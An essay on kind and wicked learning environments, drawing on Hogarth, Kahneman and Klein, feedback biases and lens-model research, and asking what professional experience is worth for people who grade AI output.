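# Kind and wicked learning environments, and what professional experience is worth in grading AI work

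## Why experience trains judgment in some jobs and not in others

The psychologist Robin Hogarth studied how people develop intuitions and when those intuitions deserve trust. He explained his answer by comparing a meteorologist with an emergency-room physician. The meteorologist gets precise and timely feedback on each forecast. The physician, as Hogarth (2003) explained in *Educar la intuición*, mostly sees only how patients respond in the short term, and rarely finds out what happens to them after they go home or move to another department. A forecast also doesn't affect the weather, but the physician acts on the diagnosis, and the treatment changes the progress that might have shown whether the diagnosis was right.

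Hogarth called conditions like the meteorologist's a kind learning environment and conditions like the physician's a wicked one. Companies that build AI systems now pay mathematicians, lawyers, policy analysts and other professionals to judge what those systems write because they have experience. If Hogarth was right, twenty years of experience can leave a person with accurate judgment or with little more than confidence, depending on the job.

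Research in hospitals supports his picture of the physician. Strauss, Morgan and colleagues (2022), in *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians*, observed and interviewed staff at two emergency departments, where clinicians had no systematic way of learning what happened to patients afterwards. To find out, some kept lists in their pockets or wrote down phone numbers, and one could follow up on only a couple of patients per shift. Most of the news that did reach them was bad.

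Hospital wards have a similar gap. Bowen, Chiovaro and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring current physicians' failure to communicate clinical feedback back to transferring physicians*, asked 38 doctors about 618 patients they had taken over from a colleague. The two doctors had been in touch about 17% of these patients. For 169 patients the new doctor had changed the diagnosis or the treatment plan, and in 119 of those cases the two never discussed the patient again. A changed plan doesn't always mean the earlier one was a mistake, and the first doctor could still have looked up the records, but these were the cases that doctor could have learned the most from. Lack of interest probably doesn't explain the gap, at least among emergency staff. In a German web survey, *The urgent need for patients' diagnoses and outcome feedback* (2025), 95.4% of respondents said they would look up the hospital's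 diagnosis if they had an official way to do it.

### Intuition as recognition

An intuition here means a judgment that comes to mind without deliberate reasoning. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who worked on chess and problem-solving, gave the standard account of where skilled intuitions come from. He wrote in 1992 that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In his account, the situation provides a cue, which is an observable feature from which a person can infer something not yet known. The cue calls up information in memory that supplies the answer.

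*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, quotes Herbert Simon's account of intuition as recognition. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, and Klein had spent his studying firefighters and others whose intuitions worked, so they had expected to disagree. Both accepted Simon's account, partly because it takes the mystery out of intuition. A chess master who sees a good move at once is drawing on an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 familiar patterns, much as a small child recognises a dog, and neither can explain how.

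Experienced nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could identify infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first, the nurses could not explain how they did it. Researchers interviewed them about particular incidents and identified the cues they had used. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The nurses' intuition was therefore based on cues that other people could examine, and the researchers used them to build a training programme for new nurses.

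Simon's account also implies that recognition returns whatever experience has stored, right or wrong. Someone who has spent years linking a cue to the wrong answer will recall it as quickly and easily as they would have recalled a right one. Hogarth emphasized that this learning is automatic. People pick up connections between events without trying to, and usually without noticing whether their experience is a good basis for learning.

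### What makes an environment kind or wicked

The idea goes back to 1978, when Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn showed that even in fairly simple tasks a person's own actions can distort the feedback on a judgment, for instance because choosing one option hides what the other would have led to. Hogarth introduced the words "kind" and "wicked" in his book *Educating Intuition* (2001). *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (Hogarth, 2002) distinguishes kind environments, where people receive timely and truthful feedback on their judgments and actions, from wicked ones, where they don't. It adds that some feedback only makes people surer of mistaken beliefs. *Educating Intuition* gives the example of a physician who spread typhoid with his own unwashed hands while he was predicting who would get it.

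*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) later widened the definition to include how closely the cases a person learns from match the cases they go on to judge. Under this definition, a learning environment is kind when feedback is prompt and accurate and the earlier cases resemble the later ones. It is wicked when feedback is late, misleading or absent, or when the later cases differ from the earlier ones.

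The word "wicked" can be confusing because the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber had already used it in 1973 to describe something else. Their "wicked problems" were public policy problems, such as crime or poverty, that have no settled definition and never reach a point where everyone agrees they are solved. Hogarth used the word for the conditions under which people learn. The two often occur together, since a policy with no agreed measure of success will not give its designers clear feedback. But a well-defined problem can also come with poor feedback. For example, an emergency physician who sets a broken wrist may never hear whether it healed straight.

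A learning environment can be difficult and still be kind. Strong chess players need about a decade of serious play to build up their store of patterns. But the rules never change and each game ends in an undisputed result, which is why the notes to an interview with Hogarth on the podcast *The Science of Success* list chess, along with learning tennis, among the kind environments. A kind environment can also involve luck. Kahneman and Klein class poker and bridge with chess as games that people can learn, even though a good bet sometimes loses, because over many hands a skilled player gets better at finding favourable bets. *Predictive judgment, continuity baselines, and earned deference in elite sport selection* (2026) also distinguishes complexity from wickedness, using "complexity" for the way a system behaves and "wickedness" for the reasons its leaders struggle to learn from it.

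"Kind" and "wicked" describe the conditions in which people learn, and it is sometimes possible to change those conditions without changing the work. Strauss and colleagues built software that took three outcomes from hospital records and showed them to the emergency physician who had treated the patient: death in hospital, a move to more intensive care within 24 hours, and a return to the emergency department within 72 hours. The twelve physicians who tried it had found such outcomes hard to look up before, and found it very easy with the software. The study tested whether the software was usable, and its effect on diagnoses was still unknown.

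*Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, an essay in the business publication Commoncog, argues from the same point that people can build themselves a kinder environment in almost any field, as investors do when they keep a journal of their decisions and review it. The essay seems right about feedback, since a journal will show investors which picks went wrong. But it seems too optimistic beyond that, because keeping a journal can't create a reliable sign of which shares will rise if the market has none.

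Most professional work probably lies somewhere between the weather office and the emergency room. Hogarth texted 24 managers from two European business schools four or five times a day, at random moments, to ask about the last decision each had made. Over four to ten working days, the managers had received or expected feedback on about 65% of their decisions. Roughly a third of that feedback took more than a week to come, and a good deal of it was uninformative. The percentages come from a small convenience sample, so they are weak evidence. But the mix of useful, slow and missing feedback is believable, and it means that "kind" and "wicked" will rarely fit a whole occupation.

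### Why confidence does not settle the matter

People generally can't feel the difference between a skilled intuition and a lucky or mistaken one. Kahneman and Klein explain that an intuitive judgment usually comes to mind as a single answer, with nothing to show whether it came from long practice or from a crude shortcut.

They illustrate the problem with a puzzle that the psychologist Shane Frederick gave to students. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Almost everyone thinks of ten cents. The right answer is five, and a few seconds of arithmetic would show it, but the students who got it wrong didn't check because their answer felt good enough. They included about half the students at places like MIT, Princeton and Harvard, and up to 90% at somewhat less selective universities.

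Kahneman had seen a more stubborn form of the same problem in the 1950s, as a young psychologist in the Israeli army. He assessed candidates for officer training from field tests and an interview, and each time he felt strongly that he knew the candidate and how the man would perform. Statistics from the training school later showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. Kahneman believed the statistics, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He named this the illusion of validity. His case suggests that feedback alone may not cure overconfidence.

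Part of the explanation is that people tend to feel confident when the information in front of them is consistent, whether or not it is reliable. Several weak pieces of evidence that repeat the same point can make people more certain than they should be. This should concern anyone who grades AI output, because language models write fluent, orderly prose, and a memo can be internally consistent but wrong about the law. That concern is an inference from the general finding and would need to be tested on actual graders.

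Confidence still has some value. Kahneman and Klein say only that its correlation with accuracy is "not consistently high", and they count the ability to notice an unfamiliar situation as a mark of real expertise. An experienced fire commander may well sense that a fire is behaving oddly and slow down. But people who lack the skill will often lack this sense too, so an employer who hears two confident people cannot tell from their confidence which of them is skilled. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend considering the judge's history instead, asking whether the environment was regular enough to learn from and whether the person had an adequate chance to learn it.

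### What graders of AI output do

A grader is someone paid or asked to judge the quality or correctness of AI output. Graders may mark an answer against a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether a legal memo names the right statute and deadline. They may also compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one, or go through a proof or memo step by step to look for where it fails. Developers use the results to measure how good a system is and to train it by rewarding the kinds of answer graders prefer.

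Many tasks can be graded without an expert. A program can compare a numerical answer with the known one, or run tests on computer code. Developers turn to experts when there is no answer key, as with a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, a piece of legal advice or a briefing on a proposed policy. The expert's grade then serves as the standard, and mistakes in it are hard to find because the developer often has little to compare it with except other experts' grades. Agreement among experts gives some reassurance, but people who trained in the same profession can share the same error.

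Some grading, such as checking a proof, is slow, deliberate work. But Hogarth argues that people have some quick response to everything they meet, and that deliberate thought then builds on it or overrules it. His example is a shopper who expects to pay around $100 for a full cart and hears the clerk announce $2,376.53. The clerk used an exact method but misplaced a decimal point, and the shopper notices the error from a rough impression. Graders presumably work in both ways too. A checker who quickly senses that a step looks suspicious knows where to slow down, and choosing between two long memos depends heavily on an overall impression. A rubric reduces that dependence but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to decide whether an argument counts as "well supported".

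People who hire graders usually go by degrees, job titles and years of practice. Researchers who study experts in the field similarly ask colleagues to name the best people, but Kahneman and Klein require evidence that the colleagues' opinion reflects successful performance. A CV seldom provides such evidence. It shows that a person has done the work for a long time, but in a wicked environment someone can do that and still learn very little about which judgments were right.

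A better question for a prospective grader is what their work has taught them to judge accurately. The answer depends on the feedback they get, how predictable the work is, and how closely past cases match present ones. On feedback, Hogarth's 2001 book lists questions that readers can ask about their own intuitions. Commoncog reprints them, and most would work well in a job interview. How many times have you made this kind of judgment? Do you really know your track record? Was the feedback clear, did it come soon, and could your own actions have affected it?

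Predictability is how reliably the visible features of a case indicate its outcome. Someone could record coin tosses accurately for thirty years and be no better at calling the next one. The match between past cases and the current task matters because a grader may have learned on quite different material. A senior lawyer who has corrected junior colleagues' drafts for decades knows the mistakes that junior lawyers make, but an AI system may make different ones.

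## How feedback is delayed, missing or distorted

Feedback fails most obviously when it never arrives, as with emergency physicians, who seldom learn what became of their patients. But people can also get regular feedback and draw the wrong lesson from it, perhaps because it came late or because their own actions helped to produce it. It matters which fault a job has, because correcting one can leave another in place. An employer who waits two years before assessing new staff will judge them more accurately but still learn nothing about the applicants who weren't hired.

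### Delay

If a physician sends a patient home with a diagnosis of muscle strain and hears two months later that the patient is well, the physician will probably conclude that the diagnosis was right. But in those two months the patient may have seen another doctor, taken a different drug or recovered from something else. Larrick and Feiler (2015) make this point about emergency rooms in *Expertise in Decision Making*, and add that the patient's own behaviour also affects the result.

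Memory adds to the problem. To learn from an outcome, the physician has to compare it with the original judgment, but after two months may have only a memory of that judgment. People who know how something turned out tend to remember having thought it more likely than they really did, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A physician who was torn between a strain and a blood clot may later remember having been fairly sure of the strain, and so see nothing to learn. Larrick and Feiler mention research finding that people who scored higher on intelligence tests showed less hindsight bias. A dated note with a probability on it is probably a safer protection, though it doesn't account for other causes that came between the judgment and the outcome.

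*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) compared people with statistical algorithms at predicting whether defendants would reoffend, with and without immediate feedback. The researchers first repeated an earlier study in which participants found out at once whether each answer was right, and people and algorithms did about equally well. On three other sets of cases the algorithms did better, by an especially large margin when participants got no immediate feedback.

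Nobody in a real court learns within seconds whether a defendant will reoffend, so the version without feedback is closer to the job. It's less clear whether the feedback taught participants which defendants reoffend or only roughly how many do.

### Outcomes the judge never sees

In selective feedback, a person learns the outcomes of only some cases, usually the ones he or she accepted. An employer who prefers graduates of famous universities, for example, finds out how the people hired perform, but not how often people without such degrees succeed, because those people are working somewhere else. If most of the hires do well, the employer is likely to conclude that the degree is a good sign, but can't know whether it predicts anything without comparing the two groups.

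An employer can see when a new hire does badly, but usually doesn't find out when a rejected candidate would have done well. An employer who tries hard to learn from mistakes will therefore learn to avoid bad hires, and may become too strict without noticing.

Everyday habits can have the same effect. Larrick and Feiler give the example of a driver who always takes the same route home and so never learns how long the others take. They also note that doctors often see a biased sample of their former patients, since only some come back. A doctor whose unhappy patients go elsewhere will think the treatment works better than it does, while one whose patients return only if they are still ill may think it works worse than it does.

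The stakes are higher in bail decisions. American judges decide millions of times a year whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a paper on how to evaluate algorithms that make such predictions, points out that we can see whether defendants return to court only if the judge releases them. Judges may think they are good at spotting dangerous defendants because few of those they release cause trouble. But a judge who jailed nearly everyone could have the same record or a cleaner one, and would never find out how many of the people in jail would have returned to court.

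Researchers comparing judges with an algorithm face the same gap. If the algorithm would have released someone whom the judge jailed, nobody knows what that person would have done. Researchers can look at released defendants with similar files, but this only partly solves the problem, because the judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the file.

A better approach is possible where courts assign cases to judges at random. A strict judge and a lenient one then see much the same mix of defendants, so the behavior of the extra people the lenient judge releases gives some idea of how those jailed by the strict judge would have behaved. Neither judge could learn this from their own cases alone, so somebody has to combine the two sets of records.

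### Predictions that make themselves come true

Feedback can be plentiful and still mislead when a person's own actions cause the outcome he predicts. Hogarth's example, which Kahneman and Klein call his most compelling, comes from the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas. In the early twentieth century, a physician often had a feeling about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with his fingers, and he did not wash his hands. The patients he picked out then came down with typhoid because he had spread it to them, which made his predictions look accurate.

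His predictions were correct because he was carrying the infection from one bed to the next. Understandably, he thought he was good at recognising early typhoid in patients who already had it.

More feedback of the same kind, or a careful diary, would only have made him surer. His track record would have impressed anyone who asked for it. To discover the error, he would have had to avoid examining some patients he expected to fall ill, or examine some he thought were safe, and then see who fell ill.

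Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, describe a milder case. A waiter in a busy restaurant believes he can tell which customers will tip well, and he gives them better service. They do tip better, but the better service could be the reason. He could find out by serving some promising customers badly and some unpromising ones well.

Such a test costs the waiter money if he was right all along. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that he would run it even if he understood the problem, because doing well enough tonight conflicts with learning something. A professional faces a harder version of this choice, because the worse service may go to a client or a patient.

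### How an unskilled selector can be right 80% of the time

Selective and self-fulfilling feedback often occur together, and the combination can make people look much more skilled than they are. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and half of them would succeed in it. A selector with no skill accepts 200 at random, of whom about 100 would have succeeded without any training. The company then trains all 200, which raises their success rate from 50% to 80%. So 160 of them succeed, and to the selector this looks like four good choices for every bad one.

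With the same training, 640 of the 800 rejected applicants would have succeeded too, which is also 80%. The selector has added nothing.

Following up the rejected applicants wouldn't be enough to reveal this. Without the training, about half of them would succeed in similar jobs elsewhere. The accepted applicants' success rate would be 30 percentage points higher, and the selector would seem to have chosen well. A fair test would require accepting a random sample of the rejected applicants and training them like everyone else.

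Other selectors could get even more misleading records. If someone chose worse than chance, so that only 40% of those accepted would have succeeded untrained, 70% would still succeed after training. A perfect selector who had to fill 800 places from the same 1,000 applicants, with no training to offer, would accept all 500 people who can do the job and 300 who can't. The perfect selector would then have the lowest success rate, 62.5%.

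Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model of such situations in a 1978 paper, *Confidence in Judgment*, to explain why people stay so confident in their judgments when many studies had found those judgments to be poor. In the model, a person judges a series of cases, acts on the favourable judgments and later sees how those cases turned out.

The number of successes depends on how accurate the judgments are and on three factors unrelated to accuracy. The base rate is the share of all cases that would turn out well anyway. The selection ratio is the share that the person accepts. The treatment effect is how much being accepted improves a case's chances, as the training did here. The person's confidence then rises or falls with how often successes and failures occur and how much each one matters to them.

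In 1981, Einhorn and Hogarth looked back at the model and reported that overconfidence in poor judgment could develop and persist under a wide range of conditions. People could get good results despite poor judgment and take those results as proof that their judgment was good.

The way people remember outcomes probably makes this worse. In experiments with simulated opinion polls, the psychologist William Estes found that people stored results as counts, not proportions. To work out a success rate, a person must also keep track of failures, which takes more attention. People also rarely look for evidence against what they believe. After five intakes like the one above, the selector will have 800 successful employees to remember, and that number may persuade the selector more than any percentage would.

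A model like this shows that confidence could grow without skill, but not how often it does. Real training may help by less than 30 points, and some employers do check their methods. Still, when an expert reports that 80% of their recommendations worked out, the arithmetic is a good reason to ask what the success rate would have been without the expert.

### Outcomes visible only up to a limit

A shop manager who orders 100 coats and sells them all learns only that at least 100 customers wanted one, whereas selling 70 would have shown the exact number. Statisticians call data like this censored, because every value above some limit shows up as the limit.

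Sales understate demand when customers want more than a shop has in stock. Suppose customers want 60, 90, 120 and 150 coats over four weeks, an average of 105. With 100 in stock each week, the manager sells 60, 90, 100 and 100, an average of 87.5. If the manager treats that average as demand and stocks 90 a week from then on, average sales will fall to 82.5 with the same demand. The shop will sell out in three of the four weeks instead of two, yet each new set of sales figures will seem to justify ordering less.

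In *Biased Judgment in Censored Environments*, Feiler, Tong and Larrick (2013) called this tendency to rely too heavily on visible figures "censorship bias". Their participants underestimated demand even though they had learned the basic principles of supply chain management and had an incentive to be accurate. In *Managerial Decision Making in Censored Environments*, Feiler (2012) found that the bias got worse when more outcomes hit the limit, when the true values varied more and when the limit kept moving. A busy shop with unpredictable customers and irregular deliveries would have all three problems.

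Something similar may happen in supermarkets. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* discusses stores where software proposes orders and staff can change them. After a product has sold out, staff who treat sales as a measure of demand may think the proposed order is too large and cut it. This is odd, because an empty shelf seems a good reason to order at least as much as the software suggests.

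Censoring can also lead managers to underestimate their employees' abilities, according to evidence in Feiler's dissertation. For instance, a manager who gives an assistant only routine work sees the assistant finish all of it but can't tell how much harder the work could have been. If the manager assumes that routine work is the assistant's limit, they will give harder work to somebody else and never correct that impression.

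People can usually tell when their feedback has been censored, which is harder with the other faults. The manager knows which weeks the coats ran out. Tong, Feiler and Larrick (2018) use this knowledge in *A Behavioral Remedy for the Censorship Bias*. Their simple technique has people write down an estimate of what demand really was in every period. In a week when the stock ran out, this presumably makes them think about the customers who left with nothing.

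### Outcomes that fit any conclusion

Sometimes the outcome is clear but doesn't show whether the advice was good. Suppose a consultant advises a struggling company to reorganise, and the next year its profits rise a little. The consultant can count this as a success. If profits had fallen, the consultant could have said they would have fallen further without the reorganisation. Either explanation might be true, but someone who would accept both can't learn from the result.

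Advisers can also seem more effective than they are because of when clients hire them. Einhorn and Hogarth point out that people are likely to ask for help with their decisions when things are going badly. A very bad year is often followed by a more ordinary one whatever anyone does, so clients' results will tend to improve after they hire an adviser, even if the advice is useless. Separating the effect of the advice from this recovery requires a comparison with similar clients who got no advice.

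A good decision can have a bad result, so people who offer this as an excuse are sometimes right. Decision theorists therefore recommend judging a decision by how the person made it. Einhorn and Hogarth see much merit in this, though they think people can't ignore outcomes altogether. The danger is that people will judge their own decisions by the reasoning only when they fail, and otherwise by the result. Writing down beforehand what would count as being wrong helps.

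In some jobs a clear result never comes. A clinical psychologist may never learn for certain whether a diagnosis was correct, and when a lawsuit settles, the lawyers have no verdict to compare with their forecasts. A grader of AI output who hears no objection to a mark may assume others agree with it, when perhaps nobody checked.

Such silence probably leads people to overrate themselves. Larrick and Feiler cite research in which people with no feedback held highly inflated beliefs about their own performance, and became more modest just from expecting prompt and accurate feedback.

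### What a profession can learn together

In a 1980 paper titled *In One Word: Not from Experience*, the psychologist Berndt Brehmer argued that learning from experience is far harder than learning in a laboratory or a classroom, according to Einhorn and Hogarth's summary. Participants in a laboratory experiment know there is a rule to find, and the experimenter tells them the right answer. At work, people may not realise there is anything to learn, or may not know what it is, and afterwards it's often unclear whether they have learned it. Einhorn and Hogarth illustrate the last difficulty by asking what, if anything, the United States learned from the Vietnam War.

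Brehmer's title is too strong if taken literally, since tennis players learn a good deal from seeing where the ball lands. It seems about right for jobs where feedback has several of these faults at once.

The main reply is that professionals can learn from other people's experience. Larrick and Feiler point out that nobody today needs to eat mushrooms to find out which are poisonous, because earlier people fell ill and others took note. Similarly, medical students learn treatments from thousands of past studies before they start seeing patients. A physician who never hears what happened to her own patients can still know which treatment works best, because other people tracked what happened to theirs.

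Experiments provide the comparison that ordinary practice lacks. If researchers assign a treatment at random, they see what happens to similar patients who didn't get it. This deals with both selective feedback and treatment effects, and the unskilled selector and the waiter would have needed an experiment like this.

The reply is a good one, but it depends on whether the profession has tested its beliefs. Experienced people can talk to each other constantly and still share a mistaken belief. For centuries, doctors shared their experience of bloodletting and taught the practice to their students, and it harmed patients. Larrick and Feiler also mention baseball teams, which overvalued speed relative to patience and power at bat until people analysed the statistics.

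Pooling experience therefore doesn't test it. If a thousand selectors compared notes on their 80% success rates, their combined records would still leave out the rejected applicants, and a textbook based on those records would repeat the selectors' mistake. Einhorn and Hogarth report a related worry from the psychologist Kenneth Hammond that experiments are the most powerful way to learn how things are connected but also the least practical, so people mostly rely on weaker methods.

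Larrick and Feiler argue that people need to practise using even well-tested professional knowledge, with quick and clear feedback, before it becomes skill. Medical rounds offer some of this, since a senior physician can correct a student on the spot, and flight simulators let pilots make mistakes that would kill them in a real aircraft. Experts can also practise on cases they seldom meet at work.

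The course for neonatal nurses combined personal and collective learning. Researchers confirmed the nurses' cues with nurses at a second hospital before teaching the cues to newcomers. A new nurse who takes the course starts with knowledge that she might otherwise have taken years to learn on the ward, or might never have learned.

An expert's knowledge can therefore be much better than their personal feedback would allow, but only on questions that somebody has properly investigated. A physician may have good reason to trust the published evidence about a drug, but not her own sense of which patients will remember to take it. Both feel like medical experience, and she may be equally confident in them.

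## How predictable the work is

Share traders get unusually good feedback. A trader who buys a share on Monday can look up its price on Tuesday, along with the price of every share he decided against, unlike an employer, who never sees how rejected applicants would have done. But Kahneman and Klein would trust his hunches about a share much less than an experienced nurse's hunches about a sick infant. They argue that if public information could show how well a share was going to do, the price would already reflect it. The trader's results, like those of coin tosses, may therefore be accurate and still contain no pattern for him to learn.

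Good feedback on an unpredictable task can even make people more confident. Suppose 1,000 traders with no skill each pick one share a year, and each pick has an even chance of beating the market. After ten years, about 11 will have beaten the market at least nine times. Their records are accurate and complete, but most of them will probably attribute their success to talent.

### Two conditions for skilled intuition

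Klein's good opinion of experts came from studying the commanders of firefighting crews. He and two colleagues had expected the commanders to choose between two options, but they usually thought of only one. They imagined carrying it out, changed it if they saw a flaw, and looked for another option only if they couldn't fix the flaw. Kahneman's doubts came from his own poor assessments of officer candidates, and from a 1954 book in which the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of human forecasts with simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every comparison, although they used only part of the information the people had.

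Kahneman and Klein both had good evidence, but it came from different kinds of work. A burning building probably gives signs before it collapses, while an interview may give very few signs of how a young man will lead soldiers in combat. After several years of discussion, they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition.

One condition is that the situation must offer valid cues, which have a stable relationship to what happens next. Environment validity is how well the available cues predict the outcome when someone uses them as well as possible. Kahneman and Klein rate it as fairly high in medicine and firefighting, and close to zero for the future price of a single share. The cues have to exist even if experts can't name them, as the neonatal nurses couldn't at first.

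The other condition is an adequate chance to learn the cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Some skills need much more practice than others, and a child can learn to tell dogs from cats far faster than a player can master chess. Talent matters too, so some people will stay unskilled even where both conditions hold.

A job can meet one condition and fail the other. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding around its structure. Steel weakens with heat in a regular way, so valid cues probably exist, but hardly any crew has seen enough fires like this to learn them. More practice, perhaps in a simulator, would help these firefighters but not the share trader.

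Cues can be valid without making the outcome certain. Kahneman and Klein describe both poker and warfare as highly valid but very uncertain environments. People need more cases to learn from when outcomes are uncertain. A poker player who wins 60% of equal, even-money bets will still be behind after 10 bets about one time in six. After 100 bets, the chance of being behind is under 2%. A keen player can make 100 bets in a few evenings, but a professional who handles four comparable cases a year would need 25 years to see 100.

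### The lens model equation

Psychologists can separate a judge's skill from the predictability of the task with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed in the middle of the twentieth century. Imagine a university tutor who predicts students' final grades from their school marks, a test score and an essay mark. A researcher fits two formulas, each a weighted sum of those three cues. One formula comes as close as possible to the grades the students really got, and the other comes as close as possible to the tutor's predictions. An equation that Ledyard Tucker published in 1964 then breaks down the tutor's accuracy:

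accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Accuracy here is the correlation between the tutor's predictions and the real grades, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The other terms are correlations too:

- Re is the correlation between the real grades and the formula fitted to them. It measures how predictable the grades are from the cues.
- Rs is the correlation between the tutor's predictions and the formula fitted to those predictions. It measures how consistently the tutor applies the same weights.
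- G is the correlation between the results of the two formulas. It is high when the tutor gives each cue about the right weight.
- C is the correlation between what the formulas leave unexplained in the grades and in the predictions. It is positive when the tutor picks up something real that the formulas miss, such as a telling combination of marks.

If C is zero, the second half of the equation disappears. A tutor with a G of 0.95 and an Rs of 0.8 then has an accuracy of 0.68 where Re is 0.9 but only 0.23 where Re is 0.3, despite being equally skilled in both jobs. A flawless judge, with G and Rs both at 1, would reach only 0.30 in the unpredictable job, while a mediocre one with 0.7 for each would reach 0.44 in the predictable job. An employer who compared only their accuracy would hire the less skilled judge.

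Knowledge outside the formulas improves accuracy more when the formulas predict badly. If the same tutor had a C of 0.2, accuracy would rise by 0.05 in the predictable job and by 0.11 in the unpredictable one. Re only approximates environment validity, because it covers what a weighted sum of the recorded cues can predict, and a person may know more than that.

### Formulas that beat the people they copy

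Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the equation to test whether a formula copied from a person could judge better than the person. Using only personality-test scores, 29 clinical psychologists had rated how psychotic each of 861 psychiatric patients seemed. Clinicians elsewhere had already diagnosed every patient as psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a separate formula to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses.

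Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists they came from. The differences were small. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical formula. But when Goldberg built the formulas from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the remaining patients, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

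The formula was derived entirely from the psychologist's judgments, but it had the advantage of consistency, because a psychologist can get tired, bored or distracted. A formula has an Rs of 1, so its accuracy is G × Re, which here was 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The typical psychologist's Rs of 0.77 reduced that to 0.24. The C part of the equation added about 0.05, because the psychologists noticed a few things that the formula left out, but this was less than the 0.07 they lost through inconsistency.

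Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient gave an accuracy of 0.35, which was higher than the typical formula's, and fitting a formula to the averages didn't improve it. Employers could also average graders' ratings of AI output, though this removes only the errors that graders don't share.

Goldberg's result needs some caution because Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that even linear formulas with random weights outperformed real judges. So a formula copied from an expert may do well mainly because weighted sums combine cues well, and only partly because of what the expert knew.

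Kahneman and Klein also cite a much larger review by Grove and colleagues (2000), which covered 136 studies comparing people's judgments with mechanical methods such as formulas, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. The mechanical method was better in 63 studies, the two did about equally well in 65, and people were better in 8. Formulas did better because they could detect weak cues and use them the same way every time. Kahneman and Klein don't conclude that the professionals were incompetent, because most of the tasks were noisy or very complex and the formulas often got them wrong too. This line of research also didn't find cases where clinicians had missed a strong cue that the formula used.

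They also need a measurable outcome, a large set of similar cases, and conditions that stay fairly stable. Much professional work lacks these, which is one reason people still do it.

### What fifty years of studies found

Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) pooled lens model results from 259 tasks in 78 papers. Average accuracy was 0.55, and the other averages were 0.81 for G, 0.79 for Re, 0.80 for Rs and 0.05 for C. Replacing the judges with formulas fitted to their own judgments would have raised average accuracy to 0.64. The 2008 journal version covers 249 tasks from 86 papers and reaches the same broad conclusions.

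In the field studies, people were clearly more consistent where the environment was more predictable, with a correlation of 0.52 between predictability (Re) and consistency (Rs). This fits Kahneman and Klein's account. The overall result seems to conflict with it, because people weighted the cues about as well, and about as consistently, in unpredictable tasks as in predictable ones. But most of the tasks came from laboratories, and in most of them the experimenter gave participants the cues, so the field studies are closer to how people learn at work.

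Experts were no more accurate than novices overall. Once Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for differences between the tasks, the experts were more consistent but no better at weighting the cues. These results are weak evidence about any particular profession, because they combine many occupations and the experts and novices often did different tasks.

With practice, accuracy rose by an average of 0.18 over about 100 trials. Surprisingly, Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that outcome feedback (learning how each case turned out) improved performance. Information about the task, such as how strongly each cue was related to the outcome, did help.

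This is probably because people can learn little from a single outcome when there are several cues and some luck. If a student with a brilliant essay gets a poor final grade, the tutor can't tell whether essays should count for less or the student was ill that spring. Earlier experiments had found that outcome feedback helped in simple tasks, such as those with two cues, but not in complex and uncertain ones. A hundred trials is short compared with a career, so people may well learn more from outcomes over many years. But in uncertain work it probably helps a great deal if someone collects the results and works out which cues matter.

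All these averages are rough. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, a later review of 31 studies, argues that earlier reviews may have biased their estimates by not correcting properly for measurement error and other features of study design.

### Predictability depends on the question

A professional can be skilled at one task and unskilled at a closely related one. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a financial analyst, who may be good at judging whether a company will do well but bad at judging whether its shares are cheap. The company's success depends on things the analyst can study, such as its customers and costs, but the share price also depends on what other investors already expect. Correctly predicting that profits will rise by 20% doesn't help the analyst pick shares if everyone else expected the same. Investors also trade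 on any pattern they find until it disappears, whereas the signs of an infection stay the same however many nurses learn to recognise them.

Predictability also depends on how far ahead the forecast is. Kahneman and Klein think long-term political forecasting is close to impossible, partly because the experts in Philip Tetlock's study did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. In their example, if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how. Next month's vote in a parliament with a large and disciplined majority is much easier to predict.

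The wording of a grading task can make the same difference. A lawyer might grade an AI system's memo on whether the cases it cites support its argument, or on whether the argument would win in court. The lawyer can check the citations by reading the cases, but the result in court also depends on the judge, the witnesses and the other side. Someone who asks only which memo is "better" may get an unknown mixture of the two judgments.

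### Why validity is hard to know in advance

When experienced people predict badly, their accuracy alone won't show whether the task is unpredictable or they are using the wrong cues. Goldberg's patients came from seven hospitals and clinics. At two of these, the test scores predicted the diagnoses equally well, with an Re of 0.55, but the typical psychologist's accuracy was 0.43 at one and 0.20 at the other. Someone who saw only the 0.20 might have concluded that the test was a poor predictor.

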